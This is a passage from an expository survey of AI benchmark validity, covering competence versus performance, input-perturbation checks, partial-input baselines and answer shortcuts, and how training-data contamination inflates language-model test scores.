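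Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, also judge competence by generality. They say that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot handle a new sum, but that a model that has learned a general method is competent, even if no human adds that way. They call the refusal to count such a method "mechanistic chauvinism". Their objection to the table would not apply if it covered every case that could arise.

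### What the score is meant to show

Stating what the score is for resolves part of this disagreement. In educational testing, Michael Kane developed an approach to validation that starts with such a statement. The evaluator writes out each inference between the marked answers and the conclusion she wants to draw, along with the assumptions it needs, and then checks the doubtful assumptions. Typically, she infers a score from the answers, then how the candidate would do on similar items, and then how he would do outside the test. A more ambitious conclusion needs more assumptions, and so more evidence.

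Under this approach, the relevant input in an AI test depends on what the score is meant to show. Suppose a test contains a passage about penguins and ten questions on it. If the score is meant to show that a model can understand an unfamiliar passage, the passage is the relevant input, and answers the model could have given without it don't count. If the score is meant to show that the model knows about penguins, only the questions are relevant input, and it doesn't matter whether the model used the passage.

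The danger is that a developer can choose the claim to fit the score. Even if a system has memorised the whole test, its score supports the claim that it answers these 500 questions correctly. Few people care whether that claim is true, and most readers will take the score to mean something stronger. The evaluator therefore has to fix the claim before seeing the score, and it should be the one readers are likely to draw.

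With that safeguard, Kane's approach seems the most useful of the three, because it shows where each of the others applies. A company that wants a model to sort its invoices, and knows what those invoices look like, needs the model to be reliable on them. The claim that a model reasons mathematically is partly about how it gets its answers, so reliability on a fixed set of problems is not enough to establish it.

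### When failures mislead

A wrong answer can also mislead. Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows (its competence) from what it does (its performance). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Chaz Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists suspected that the babies just had poor control of their hands, so they tried a test that required only looking. Babies stared longer at a floating object than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating object surprised them.

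Allowing for such obstacles does not always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this second failure makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

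Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction in both directions. A student who cheats succeeds without competence, and a student who panics fails despite having it. They complain that AI researchers readily use the distinction to discount a model's successes but hardly ever to excuse its failures. For example, a model often does worse when researchers ask it which of two sentences is better English than when they check which sentence it rates as more probable. Answering the question requires the model to judge grammar as well as follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from tests of whether a model can track a person's false beliefs. A model that cannot reply in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story.

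Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. In one comparison, people handled deeply nested sentences better than models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

### Changing the input

To check whether a system derived its answer from the relevant input, an evaluator can change that input so that the right answer changes, and see whether the system gives the new answer. Suppose an item says that a ferry leaves at 9.40 and takes 35 minutes, and asks when it arrives. The right answer is 10.15, but it becomes 10.30 if the evaluator changes the crossing time to 50 minutes.

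A system that now answers 10.30 has probably used the crossing time. One that still answers 10.15 has probably recalled the original item, or at least ignored the part that changed. If it answers 10.20, she learns less, because it may have responded to the change but made an arithmetic mistake. She should also make changes that don't affect the right answer, such as turning the ferry into a bus, and check that the response stays the same. Harding and Sharadin propose using both kinds of change to tell whether an output is an attempt at the task.

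The test misses several cases. Block's machine passes it because it stores a sensible reply to every version of every question. A real system can also pass if the changed versions have leaked too, or if it can look up the new answer.

Changing the input is informative only if the clue does not change with it. Hans the horse would have passed a test that simply gave him new sums, because the timing of his cue changed whenever the sum did. Pfungst separated the cue from the correct answer by moving his head at the wrong count.

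A system can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In 2023 one group of researchers reported that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, in which the solver works out how one string of letters changed and applies the same change to another string. A second group gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order, found that they did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the scrambled version required the models to count positions in the new alphabet, which they did badly without a tool for running code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet. As Millière and Rathkopf describe it, the models might have done worse because they counted badly rather than because they reasoned badly by analogy. An evaluator can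 guard against this by separately testing whether the system can do the extra work that a changed item requires.

Some items have no details that can be changed without changing what they test. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" includes no passage or number from which to derive the answer, and replacing "Australia" with "Austria" tests a different fact. Items can also be reworded, but nobody can say exactly how much rewording is enough to stop a model from answering from memory.

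### Hard cases

A child who has memorised the multiplication table answers 56 to 7 × 8 without calculating. She still uses the numbers in the question, since she answers 63 if the 8 becomes a 9. Memory is what a test should measure if the claim is that she knows her products up to 12 × 12. To test whether she can multiply, the evaluator needs to ask for something like 37 × 48, which she will work out using her memorised table, so recall can be part of solving. A computer can store much more than a child, so a question that an evaluator can safely assume is new to a pupil may not be new to a computer. For example, a table of every product of two four-digit numbers has 81 million entries, which no child could learn but an ordinary laptop could hold.

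A doctor reads that a patient's pain began around the navel and moved to the lower right of the abdomen, and she immediately recognises appendicitis. Quick recognition like this is a large part of medical skill, and she used the symptoms to reach her answer. It would be different if she had recognised the wording of an exam question and remembered its answer. To tell the two apart, an examiner could add that the patient had their appendix removed ten years ago. A doctor who uses the case notes will look for another explanation, while one who remembers the exam question will probably still answer "appendicitis".

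Candidates in an open-book law exam may consult the statutes, and the score is meant to show that they can apply the law with the books in front of them, so looking things up is part of the ability being tested. But if one candidate's copy has a worked answer to the exam question in an appendix and she copies it, her score doesn't show that she can apply the law. Similarly, the BrowseComp benchmark tests AI agents' skill at searching, but a correct answer isn't good evidence of that skill if the agent found the benchmark's own answers.

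A pupil who has memorised a proof and also understands it is a harder case. A flawless copy of a long proof is only slight evidence of understanding, because a classmate who memorised it without understanding could write the same lines. It is still some evidence, because a long proof is easier to remember if it makes sense, and pupils who learn one by rote tend to drop a step or swap two symbols. It would be weaker evidence still for a machine that reproduces long texts easily. To find out, a teacher can ask which step fails without one of the assumptions, which a pupil who understands the proof should be able to answer.

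In the last case, the solver could have solved the item but saw the answer first. Like Sosa's archer, he has the skill but did not succeed because of it. His answer is no evidence of his ability, even though he has it. If the evaluator changes the numbers and he solves the new version, she has good evidence of his ability, all of it from the new version.

Something similar can happen inside a model. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments on small networks trained to do clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as the hours do. The networks first memorised the answers in their training data and then developed a general method. For a while they contained both, and the memorised answers interfered with the general method on new problems. A model that has memorised an answer may therefore also be able to work it out.

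### No evidence is not evidence against

A leaked test does not show that a system lacks the ability the test was meant to measure, though people often conclude that it does. Similarly, the reading on a thermometer stuck at 37°C is no evidence of whether a patient is well or ill. An evaluator who learns that a model took its answers from a leak should return to the odds she would have given without that test. If other tests had put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of the ability, they should remain 3 to 1.

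Copying can be evidence of inability if people who lack the ability copy more often. Suppose 10% of pupils who can solve a problem copy the answer, and 40% of those who cannot solve it do too. Learning that a pupil copied should then divide the odds that the pupil can solve the problem by four. This evidence comes from the pupil's decision to copy, and an evaluator can use it only if she knows something about who copies. The same reasoning does not apply to a model whose training data contained the answers, because the model did not choose that data.

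Landgrebe and Smith treat leaks as evidence that models lack ability, as well as a weakness in the evidence that they have it. They write of an "inability to cope with novel situations" after comparing scores of more than 70% on a public benchmark of programming tasks, whose solutions had partly leaked, with about 23% for leading models on a newer benchmark designed to limit leaks. By their own account, the newer tasks were also longer and harder, so leaks explain only part of the gap. And a model that solves 23% of hard, unfamiliar programming tasks has shown some ability to cope with novelty. A leaked benchmark also does not support Landgrebe and Smith's separate mathematical argument that machines cannot reach general intelligence, though it does remove one piece of evidence that opponents might have used against that argument.

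## Answering from clues when the relevant input is missing

If the questions on a reading test can't be answered without the passage, a system that never sees the passage should do no better than guessing. Researchers can check this by giving the system only the questions and the answer options. Its score is called a partial-input baseline. A baseline well above guessing usually means that the test contains shortcuts, which are clues that predict the right answer but are not part of the ability being tested.

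Here is an invented item from a reading test:

*According to the passage, which two metals did the smith melt together?*

- (a) copper and zinc
- (b) copper and tin
- (c) lead and tin
- (d) iron and nickel

A test-taker can get this right without seeing the passage or even the question. Copper and tin each appear in two options, while every other metal appears once. Only (b), the correct answer, has both. Examiners call this pattern a convergence cue. Item writers often create it by accident because they make wrong options by changing one part of the right answer at a time.

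A second test-taker also picks (b), because she knows that copper and tin make bronze and guesses that a question about mixing metals is about bronze. She has used some knowledge of metals, whereas the first test-taker only counted words, but neither has read the passage about the smith. If the passage had described him making old-fashioned pewter from lead and tin, the answer would have been (c) and both would have been wrong.

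### Comparing the baseline with chance and with the full score

A partial-input baseline means little without the score from guessing to compare it with. Guessing scores 25% on a test with four equally common answers, but it can score much higher when one answer is more common than the others. If two thirds of the answers to a set of yes/no questions are "yes", a system that always answers "yes" scores 67%.

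Berzak and Malmaud (2020), in *STARC*, found that machines could correctly answer 47% of the questions in RACE, a standard multiple-choice reading benchmark, without the passages. A system would get about that score if it worked out 29% of the answers from clues and guessed the rest at random.

The second comparison is with the full-input score, the score a system gets with nothing removed. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports both scores for English exams at four levels, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced), and for RACE++, an extended version of RACE. One system had the passages, and another trained and answered with only the questions and options. The last column shows the share of the above-chance score that remains without the passage, calculated as (baseline − chance) / (full-input score − chance), with chance at 25%.

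| Test | With passage | Without passage | Share of above-chance score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 86.8% | 59.4% | 56% |
| B1 | 90.4% | 50.4% | 39% |
| B2 | 73.4% | 48.6% | 49% |
| C1 | 56.9% | 51.4% | 83% |
| C2 | 64.1% | 48.7% | 61% |

The baseline scores, without the passage, are almost the same for B1 and C1, but having the passage raises the score by 40 points at B1 and by less than 6 at C1. Comparing only the baselines would miss this difference. A correct answer is 1.8 times as probable with the passage as without it at B1, but only 1.1 times as probable at C1, where it is hardly any evidence of reading.

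The baseline barely changes from level to level. The researchers take this as evidence that the advanced exams are harder because they demand more comprehension, as the examiners intended, and that seems right. A system that can't manage the harder reading therefore scores little higher than it could from clues alone.

### The SAT without its passages

People can do this too, and in the 1990s psychologists debated what it meant for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave 197 college students the exam's reading questions without the passages, across two experiments. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz's group concluded that the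 reading task depends substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

In *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, Freedle and Kostin (1994) replied that Katz's group had exaggerated. They used regression to find which of 65 measurable features, 46 of the passages and 19 of the questions, predicted how hard an item was. In their own answer, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Katz's group wrote that passage features accounted for a large part of the variation in difficulty in this analysis, sometimes more than half, and that question features accounted for little.

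One weakness of that method is that the two kinds of feature are probably correlated, since a passage full of technical words tends to have technical questions. Katz and Lautenschlager (2001), in *The Contribution of Passage and No-Passage Factors to Item Performance*, separated them by experiment instead and got the opposite result. Factors that operate without the passage explained up to three quarters of the systematic variation in difficulty.

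Neither regression can establish how students answer when they have the passage. Suppose 30%, 40% and 50% of students get three questions right without the passage, and 60%, 70% and 80% get them right with it. The first set of figures predicts the second perfectly, so no-passage factors "explain" all the variation in difficulty, even though the passage raises the share of correct answers by 30 percentage points on every question.

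Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave verbally able students in eight secondary schools questions intended for a revised SAT, without the passages. Education Week (1994) reported that these 350 students scored above chance but did worse than 10,000 others who had taken the new test with its passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. The passages evidently helped the students who had them, and the comparison may understate how much if the 350 were better than average at verbal tasks.

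Powers and Wilson also asked the students how they had chosen their answers. The most common strategies were to pick answers that fitted the other questions and to reconstruct the missing passage's theme from all the questions and options. These strategies were also the most likely to work. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, Freedle and Kostin (1996) found that students guessed a larger share of answers correctly when they saw more questions about a missing passage. They argued that people look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, and concluded that the SAT was probably a valid reading test. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, a study of two forms of the revised exam, found the same high scores without passages but classed more than 60% of the items as flawed.

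### Hypotheses without premises

Machine-learning researchers found the same problem in tests of natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the system has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI. A worker who has to contradict "A woman is feeding a horse" may well write "The woman is not feeding a horse", and a system can then guess the label from the word "not" alone.

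In 2018 two groups, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, showed that a program given only the hypothesis could score well above chance on both datasets. Negation was one of the strongest clues to a contradiction. A later dataset, ANLI (2020), was meant to prevent this by asking writers for hypotheses that fooled strong models.

The same check works for questions about pictures, where the picture is the relevant input. A model asked the colour of the banana in a photograph can answer "yellow" without the photograph, and will be wrong only when the banana is green or brown. Chance is a poor comparison here because these questions list no options to pick from at random. A better one is the score from always giving the most common answer to that kind of question.

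### Answering from the options alone

With multiple-choice tests, researchers can also remove the question and leave only the options. Models still beat chance on many benchmarks, and critics often treat this as proof that the benchmarks are faulty. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, argue that these scores exaggerate the fault because they combine two ways of answering. In their example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it may notice what the other three have in common, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and answer that question. Balepur and colleagues think only the first is a serious problem.

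To tell the two apart, they had three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) answer from the options and then guess the missing question. GPT-5 also judged whether each guess meant the same as the real question. An item counted as having a shortcut if the models got the answer right but guessed a different question.

The team then audited 12 benchmarks, taking up to 1,000 items from each. The models could answer 83% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from the options alone. But they usually guessed the question as well, so only 6% counted as having shortcuts. The share of items with shortcuts was 12% for MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, 23% for SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, and 31% for HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a description.

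The figure for TruthfulQA may well be too low. A model that guesses the question correctly did not necessarily use that guess to choose its answer. BenchMarker also checks items for writing faults, and TruthfulQA was the only one of the 12 benchmarks where it found widespread convergence cues, so a model could have picked the option that shared most with the others and only then worked out the question. It could also have remembered the question, because the team found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. GPT-5's judgments are also imperfect. They agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items used to check them, but calling every item free of shortcuts would have agreed on 64%.

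Adding more wrong options does not necessarily reduce shortcuts. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by language models, yet BenchMarker reports the same shortcut rate for both, 12%. Average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, but some of that fall came from flawed items. The share of items with more than one correct option appears to have risen from 10% to 22%. In one item, about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the official answer is "zero" and one of the supposedly wrong options is "does not change".

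### Shortcuts or memory?

A model that answers correctly with part of an item missing may be using clues, or it may recognise the item from its training data. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to find out which. They tested eight large language models and some smaller, older systems on natural language inference. They deleted all the nouns from both sentences in each item, rather than removing one sentence entirely. "A woman is feeding a horse" becomes "A is feeding a", from which a person can infer very little.

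Every system that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance score on MNLI, and between 14% and 29% on ANLI, which was built to exclude easy clues. The exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers and kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though the researchers ran it on only 400 items from each.

If the models had memorised MNLI, they should have done better on items whose text was in their training data. The developers of two of the models, OLMo 3 7B and 32B, publish their training data, so the researchers searched an earlier version of it for the test items. They then made 80 comparisons, across four models, between items whose premises appeared there and items whose premises did not. Only seven showed a clear difference, when chance alone would produce about four, and in some of the seven the models did worse on the items whose premises appeared. This is evidence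 against the models having memorised the premises. Too few of the hypotheses appeared in the data for a similar comparison, so the researchers could not rule out that the models had memorised complete items.

The researchers therefore made items that no model could have seen. They took sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and had two other models write hypotheses for them in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples. The other ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the results, and the researchers kept only items where the volunteers agreed with the intended label. This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without those clues, as well as 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

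When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their above-chance scores on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the items without the clues (37% to 57%). The models could not have memorized either set. The researchers then removed everything except nouns and verbs, which also removed words like "not" and "never". The seven models they tested this way kept less of their above-chance scores on the MNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%).

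That reversal is good evidence for shortcuts, because the advantage disappeared along with the words that carried the clues. The evidence is limited, though, because most items had a label from only one volunteer, no volunteer was a native speaker of English, and the hypotheses without clues were also longer. The new items show that a model can behave this way without having memorised anything, but they don't rule out that some models had memorised MNLI itself.

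A model may also do well without the relevant input because it already knows the subject. BioASQ has yes/no questions about biomedicine, each with passages of evidence. A simple program that looked only at the words of the question did no better on recent test questions than answering "yes" every time, so by that measure the questions contained no clues. Yet when researchers removed all the evidence, five language models kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance at ranking questions whose answer is "yes" above those whose answer is "no", probably because they already knew the biomedicine. So a weak system's low score without the relevant input does not show that a stronger system needs that input.

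### When a model has a clue but doesn't need it

A high partial-input baseline shows that a system could answer without the relevant input. It doesn't show that a system given the input ignored it, though people often conclude this. A student who could have picked copper and tin by counting may have read about the smith anyway. The inference is even weaker in the Cambridge comparison, because the baseline and the full-input score came from different systems.

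Balepur and colleagues ran ten models on the complete items and found that they did no better overall on items with shortcuts. One might expect them to do better on those items if they got many of their marks from shortcuts. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, accuracy was 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on the others. It was lower on the shortcut items in ten benchmarks, the same in SocialIQA and higher only in SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. If every item counts equally, instead of every benchmark, both averages are 77%. Removing the shortcut items changed no model's overall score by more than half a point, and the ten models stayed in the same order.

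This is reassuring about the rankings, but it is weaker evidence of how the models answered. BenchMarker counts an item as free of shortcuts if the models can work out the question from the options, and such items are probably among the easiest, which would raise the average for the comparison group. When the team instead compared all the items that models could answer from the options with all those they couldn't, accuracy was much higher on the first group. This gap doesn't show that the models used clues either, because an item on a familiar subject is easier both with and without its question.

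The new items from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give a better estimate of how much clues help a model that has the whole item. With no words removed, the eight models correctly labelled 98% to 100% of the MNLI-style items, which contain the clues, and 93% to 98% of the items without them. Each model scored only 1 to 5 points higher with the clues. A model may rely on "not" when the nouns are missing and still use the whole sentence when it is available.

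However, these items were easy, so the models had little room to gain from clues. Clues probably matter more when a problem is near the limit of a system's ability, as with the Cambridge system at C1, where the full-input score was low enough for clues to account for nearly all of it.

### When working out the question counts as ability

Defenders of multiple-choice tests can reply that inferring a missing question or passage is itself reasoning. Donald Powers expressed this view in the title of his 1995 reanalysis of the SAT data, *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*. The description is fair, because reconstructing the theme of a passage from a handful of questions takes skill, and a person who knew nothing about recycling would not guess the question about the soda can.

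Whether this defence works depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. If the claim is that a model knows which household items can be recycled, the model has used that knowledge, so its answer is almost as good evidence as if it had read the question. The defence also works for a claim about general verbal reasoning. Students who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal scores, so a college that wants to know which applicants are better with words may not mind much how they answered.

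This defence does not work for the claim that a model, or a student, can understand an unfamiliar passage. The students in Powers and Wilson's study found the theme in questions written by somebody who had read the passage. Outside the exam, a reader gets a contract or a letter with no questions attached. The defence also fails for the claim that a model can answer questions unaided, because the options contain information that a user would not supply. A patient, for example, does not arrive with a list of four diagnoses that is certain to include the right one. To test claims like that, evaluators can ask for a free answer instead.

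Prior knowledge is the hardest case. Liusie and Raina (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, found that when a system could answer a reading question without the passage, people often could too. They suggest that test designers decide for themselves what general knowledge is acceptable, and offer two measures. One, the expected number of options, is close to 4 if a system without the passage assigns four options about equal probability, and close to 1 if it assigns nearly all the probability to one option. The other measures how much the passage matters to the answer.

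Answering BioASQ from prior knowledge is fine if the score is meant to show that a model knows biomedicine. But suppose a hospital wants a system to read new trials and report what they found. Eventually a trial will contradict what the system learned in training, and the hospital will need it to report the new result. A high BioASQ score is weak evidence that it would, because the models could answer most of the questions without reading any evidence.

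## Answers remembered from training: what contamination does to scores

A model that answers a biomedical question without the evidence may know biomedicine, or it may have seen the question and its answer in training. The second case is contamination, meaning answer leakage through training data that contain test items, their answers or close variants of them. Researchers have measured its effect mainly by planting test items in the training data of small models and by giving finished models new versions of old tests.

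### What the training data might contain

Suppose a benchmark includes this question: "A baker sells 18 loaves at £3 each and 12 at £4 each. How much money does she take?" The answer is £102. Several kinds of text could help a model answer it.

| Text in the training data | Example | What a model could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy with the answer | The item, followed by "£102" | The answer |
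| Question only | The item with no answer | Familiarity with the wording |
| Paraphrase | "A woman's stall sold a dozen £4 loaves and 18 at £3, so she took £102." | The answer, if the model connects the two wordings |
| Translation | The item and its answer in French | The answer, if the model connects the two languages |
| Discussion | A teacher complains online that half the class wrote £210 instead of £102 | The answer, or a strong hint |
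| Another task of the same type | A problem about 25 cakes at £2 and 10 at £5 | The method |

A question without its answer gives away much less than a question with it, but it can still do harm, because one item can contain the answer to another. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that all the commonly used benchmarks had this problem or contained near-duplicate questions.

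Translations can leak answers too. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which researchers further trained a model on English benchmarks translated into other languages. Its scores on the English originals rose, although a search of the training data for the English items would have found nothing.

The last row of the table is the hardest to classify. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls a training text a semantic duplicate of a benchmark item if their logical structure is so similar that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if they have no sentence in common. The paper argues that higher scores on reasoning benchmarks partly reflect an increase in this "soft" contamination.

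The cakes problem arguably fits that definition, though a school would call it revision. Practice with cakes taught the model to do two-step sums about prices, so the loaves item can still test that ability. But the item is useless for testing whether the model can work out unfamiliar kinds of problem, even though no training text contained the answer, £102.

### Planting a test in the training data

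A model learns by predicting the next word, so each copy of the baker question in its training data makes "£102" a little more probable as the answer, without any arithmetic.

Schaeffer and Kazdan's team measured how the number of copies of a test in the training data affects a model's score. They trained models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the test items from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. Each model then wrote out solutions to the 5,000 test problems, and a program checked the final answers.

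With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies their scores jumped, and the most contaminated models got nearly every problem right. A hundred copies is heavy contamination. One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens (words and parts of words), and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training text and 3,162 copies would make up nearly two thirds.

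The researchers then reworded the problems but kept the numbers, so the answers stayed the same. No model solved more than 0.04% of them, or two problems in 5,000. When the researchers kept the wording and changed the numbers, every model scored zero. These models had only memorised strings of text, so a near-perfect score is possible with no mathematical ability. Not every contaminated model is necessarily this brittle, and the experiment with translations suggests that a larger one might well recognise a reworded problem.

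A single copy did leave a trace, even though it did not raise the score. The trace shows up in the loss, which measures how improbable a model finds a text, in this case the reference solutions. As developers spend more computing power C on training, loss usually falls along a curve towards a floor:

loss = E + k · C^(−α)

Here k and α are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. The researchers estimated E at 3.59 with no copies of the test in the training data and 0.03 with 316 copies. A single copy brought almost every model's loss below 3.59. By this estimate, one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited computing power spent on clean text would, though the estimate extrapolates very far from five small models.

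Long solutions are harder to recite than short ones, because each word is another chance to go wrong. A model with a steady 99% chance of getting each token right would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In practice, a model usually becomes more certain as it gets further into a text it has memorised. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss on the t-th token as roughly B + A·t^(−α), which makes the probability of reciting T tokens about

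P(T) = exp[−B(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)]

If B is well above zero, P(T) shrinks exponentially, so long recitations are practically impossible. If B is close to zero and α is greater than 1, P(T) levels off at about exp[−A/(α − 1)], so the model has a fair chance of reciting a solution of any length.

Randomness in the output also affects scores. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most probable one. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable word, and heavily contaminated models scored almost the same on long solutions as on short ones. When the temperature was raised to 1, the largest model, with 316 copies in its training data, lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400.

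Long answers don't necessarily protect a benchmark. These models could reach the final answer only by reciting the solution that led to it, but a more capable model might remember just the "£102" and write its own working around it.

Later training can weaken a model's memory of test answers. When the researchers trained for up to 16 times as long on fresh text, the loss on MATH fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones. They also trained the models a second time, on MATH's official practice problems, which are separate from the test. This reduced the test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and raised it for models that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, the practice reduced the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were apparently learning some mathematics while forgetting the answers they had memorised, and for models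 this small, the memorised answers had reduced the test loss more than the mathematics did.

### How models forget

Bordt and colleagues had already studied this forgetting with multiple-choice questions. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks, planted some in the training data 4, 12 or as many as 144 times, and held back 10,000 others from every model. The models had up to 1.6 billion parameters. The table shows each model's accuracy after training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio recommended in an influential 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla.

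| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies were enough to raise the larger models' scores by 15 points, whereas 10 copies of MATH hardly changed anything. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of test. In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the wrong ones, so a faint memory can be enough to change its answer. In the group's preliminary runs, even a single copy often moved accuracy by one or two points.

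But most developers now train on much more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, reportedly more than 10 times as much for Llama 3 70B. When Bordt's group trained their smallest model on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies gave it an 18-point advantage on the planted questions. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero.

To see how this happens, they planted all the copies early in training and then continued with new text. After as much of it as the Chinchilla ratio prescribes for a whole training run, the model still did better on the planted questions than on others. After five times that amount, it did no better, even on questions it had seen 144 times. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the model only partly forgot the questions.

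The same thing happened in OLMo-7B, a larger open model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training, and its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. Scores on two of the benchmarks returned to normal, while scores on the other two were still about 2 points too high.

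One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate at step i is γᵢ and the weight decay setting is λ, that step multiplies an earlier update's contribution to the parameters by (1 − γᵢλ). With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of the contribution is left after 100,000 steps. Forgetting in the experiments was faster than weight decay alone would predict, so the researchers used this calculation as a cautious estimate of forgetting in large models. They concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and the much larger Llama 3 405B the first 10%, but the calculation doesn't show whether Llama forgot any of the other 90%.

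Contamination thus appears to have a large effect in one set of experiments and almost none in another. *The Contamination Paradox* (2025), by several of the researchers behind the MATH study, argues that how much of a test a model memorises depends on its capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and its incentive, meaning how much memorising the test would reduce its overall training loss. The incentive depends on the dose, which is the test's share of the training text. If a test makes up 2% of the text, predicting it perfectly reduces the overall loss noticeably. A single copy of MATH would be about one ten-millionth of the 15 trillion tokens reportedly used to train Llama 3 70B, so reaching 2% would take more than 200,000 copies. A model that size would memorise the test at a much lower dose, but a few stray copies probably would not be enough for it to memorise much.

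This explanation fits both sets of results, but timing matters as well as dose. In Bordt's models, questions that appeared early in training had the least effect, and questions spread evenly through training had the most. A leak in the last stage of training is especially worrying because no new text follows it.

### Published models that recite the test

Forgetting evidently does not protect every modern model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four recent base models, which have had only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model a benchmark item and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, solved a problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their official solutions, although none of that text was in its input. It even reproduced a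 typing error, "examble".

The researchers counted an item as leaked only if a model reproduced the question, any options and the official answer exactly. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
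| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. It had also leaked 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. It wrote the items in their published order, which suggests that it had trained on whole test files. The assumption of a shared leak, in which all the items leak together, is therefore realistic.

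The last column is too low as an estimate of ability, because it assumes that a model could not have solved any of the leaked problems by itself. On HumanEval, this gives ERNIE a score of 3.66%. The estimate may also be too high in places, because a model can remember an answer without reciting the whole item. The table does show that contamination differs greatly between models of the same generation, so no single correction would suit all of them.

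### New tests matched to old ones

Another way to estimate the effect of contamination is to write new items that closely match the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. If the sets are equally hard and the model does better on the old one, the likely reason is that its training included the old items or was aimed at them.

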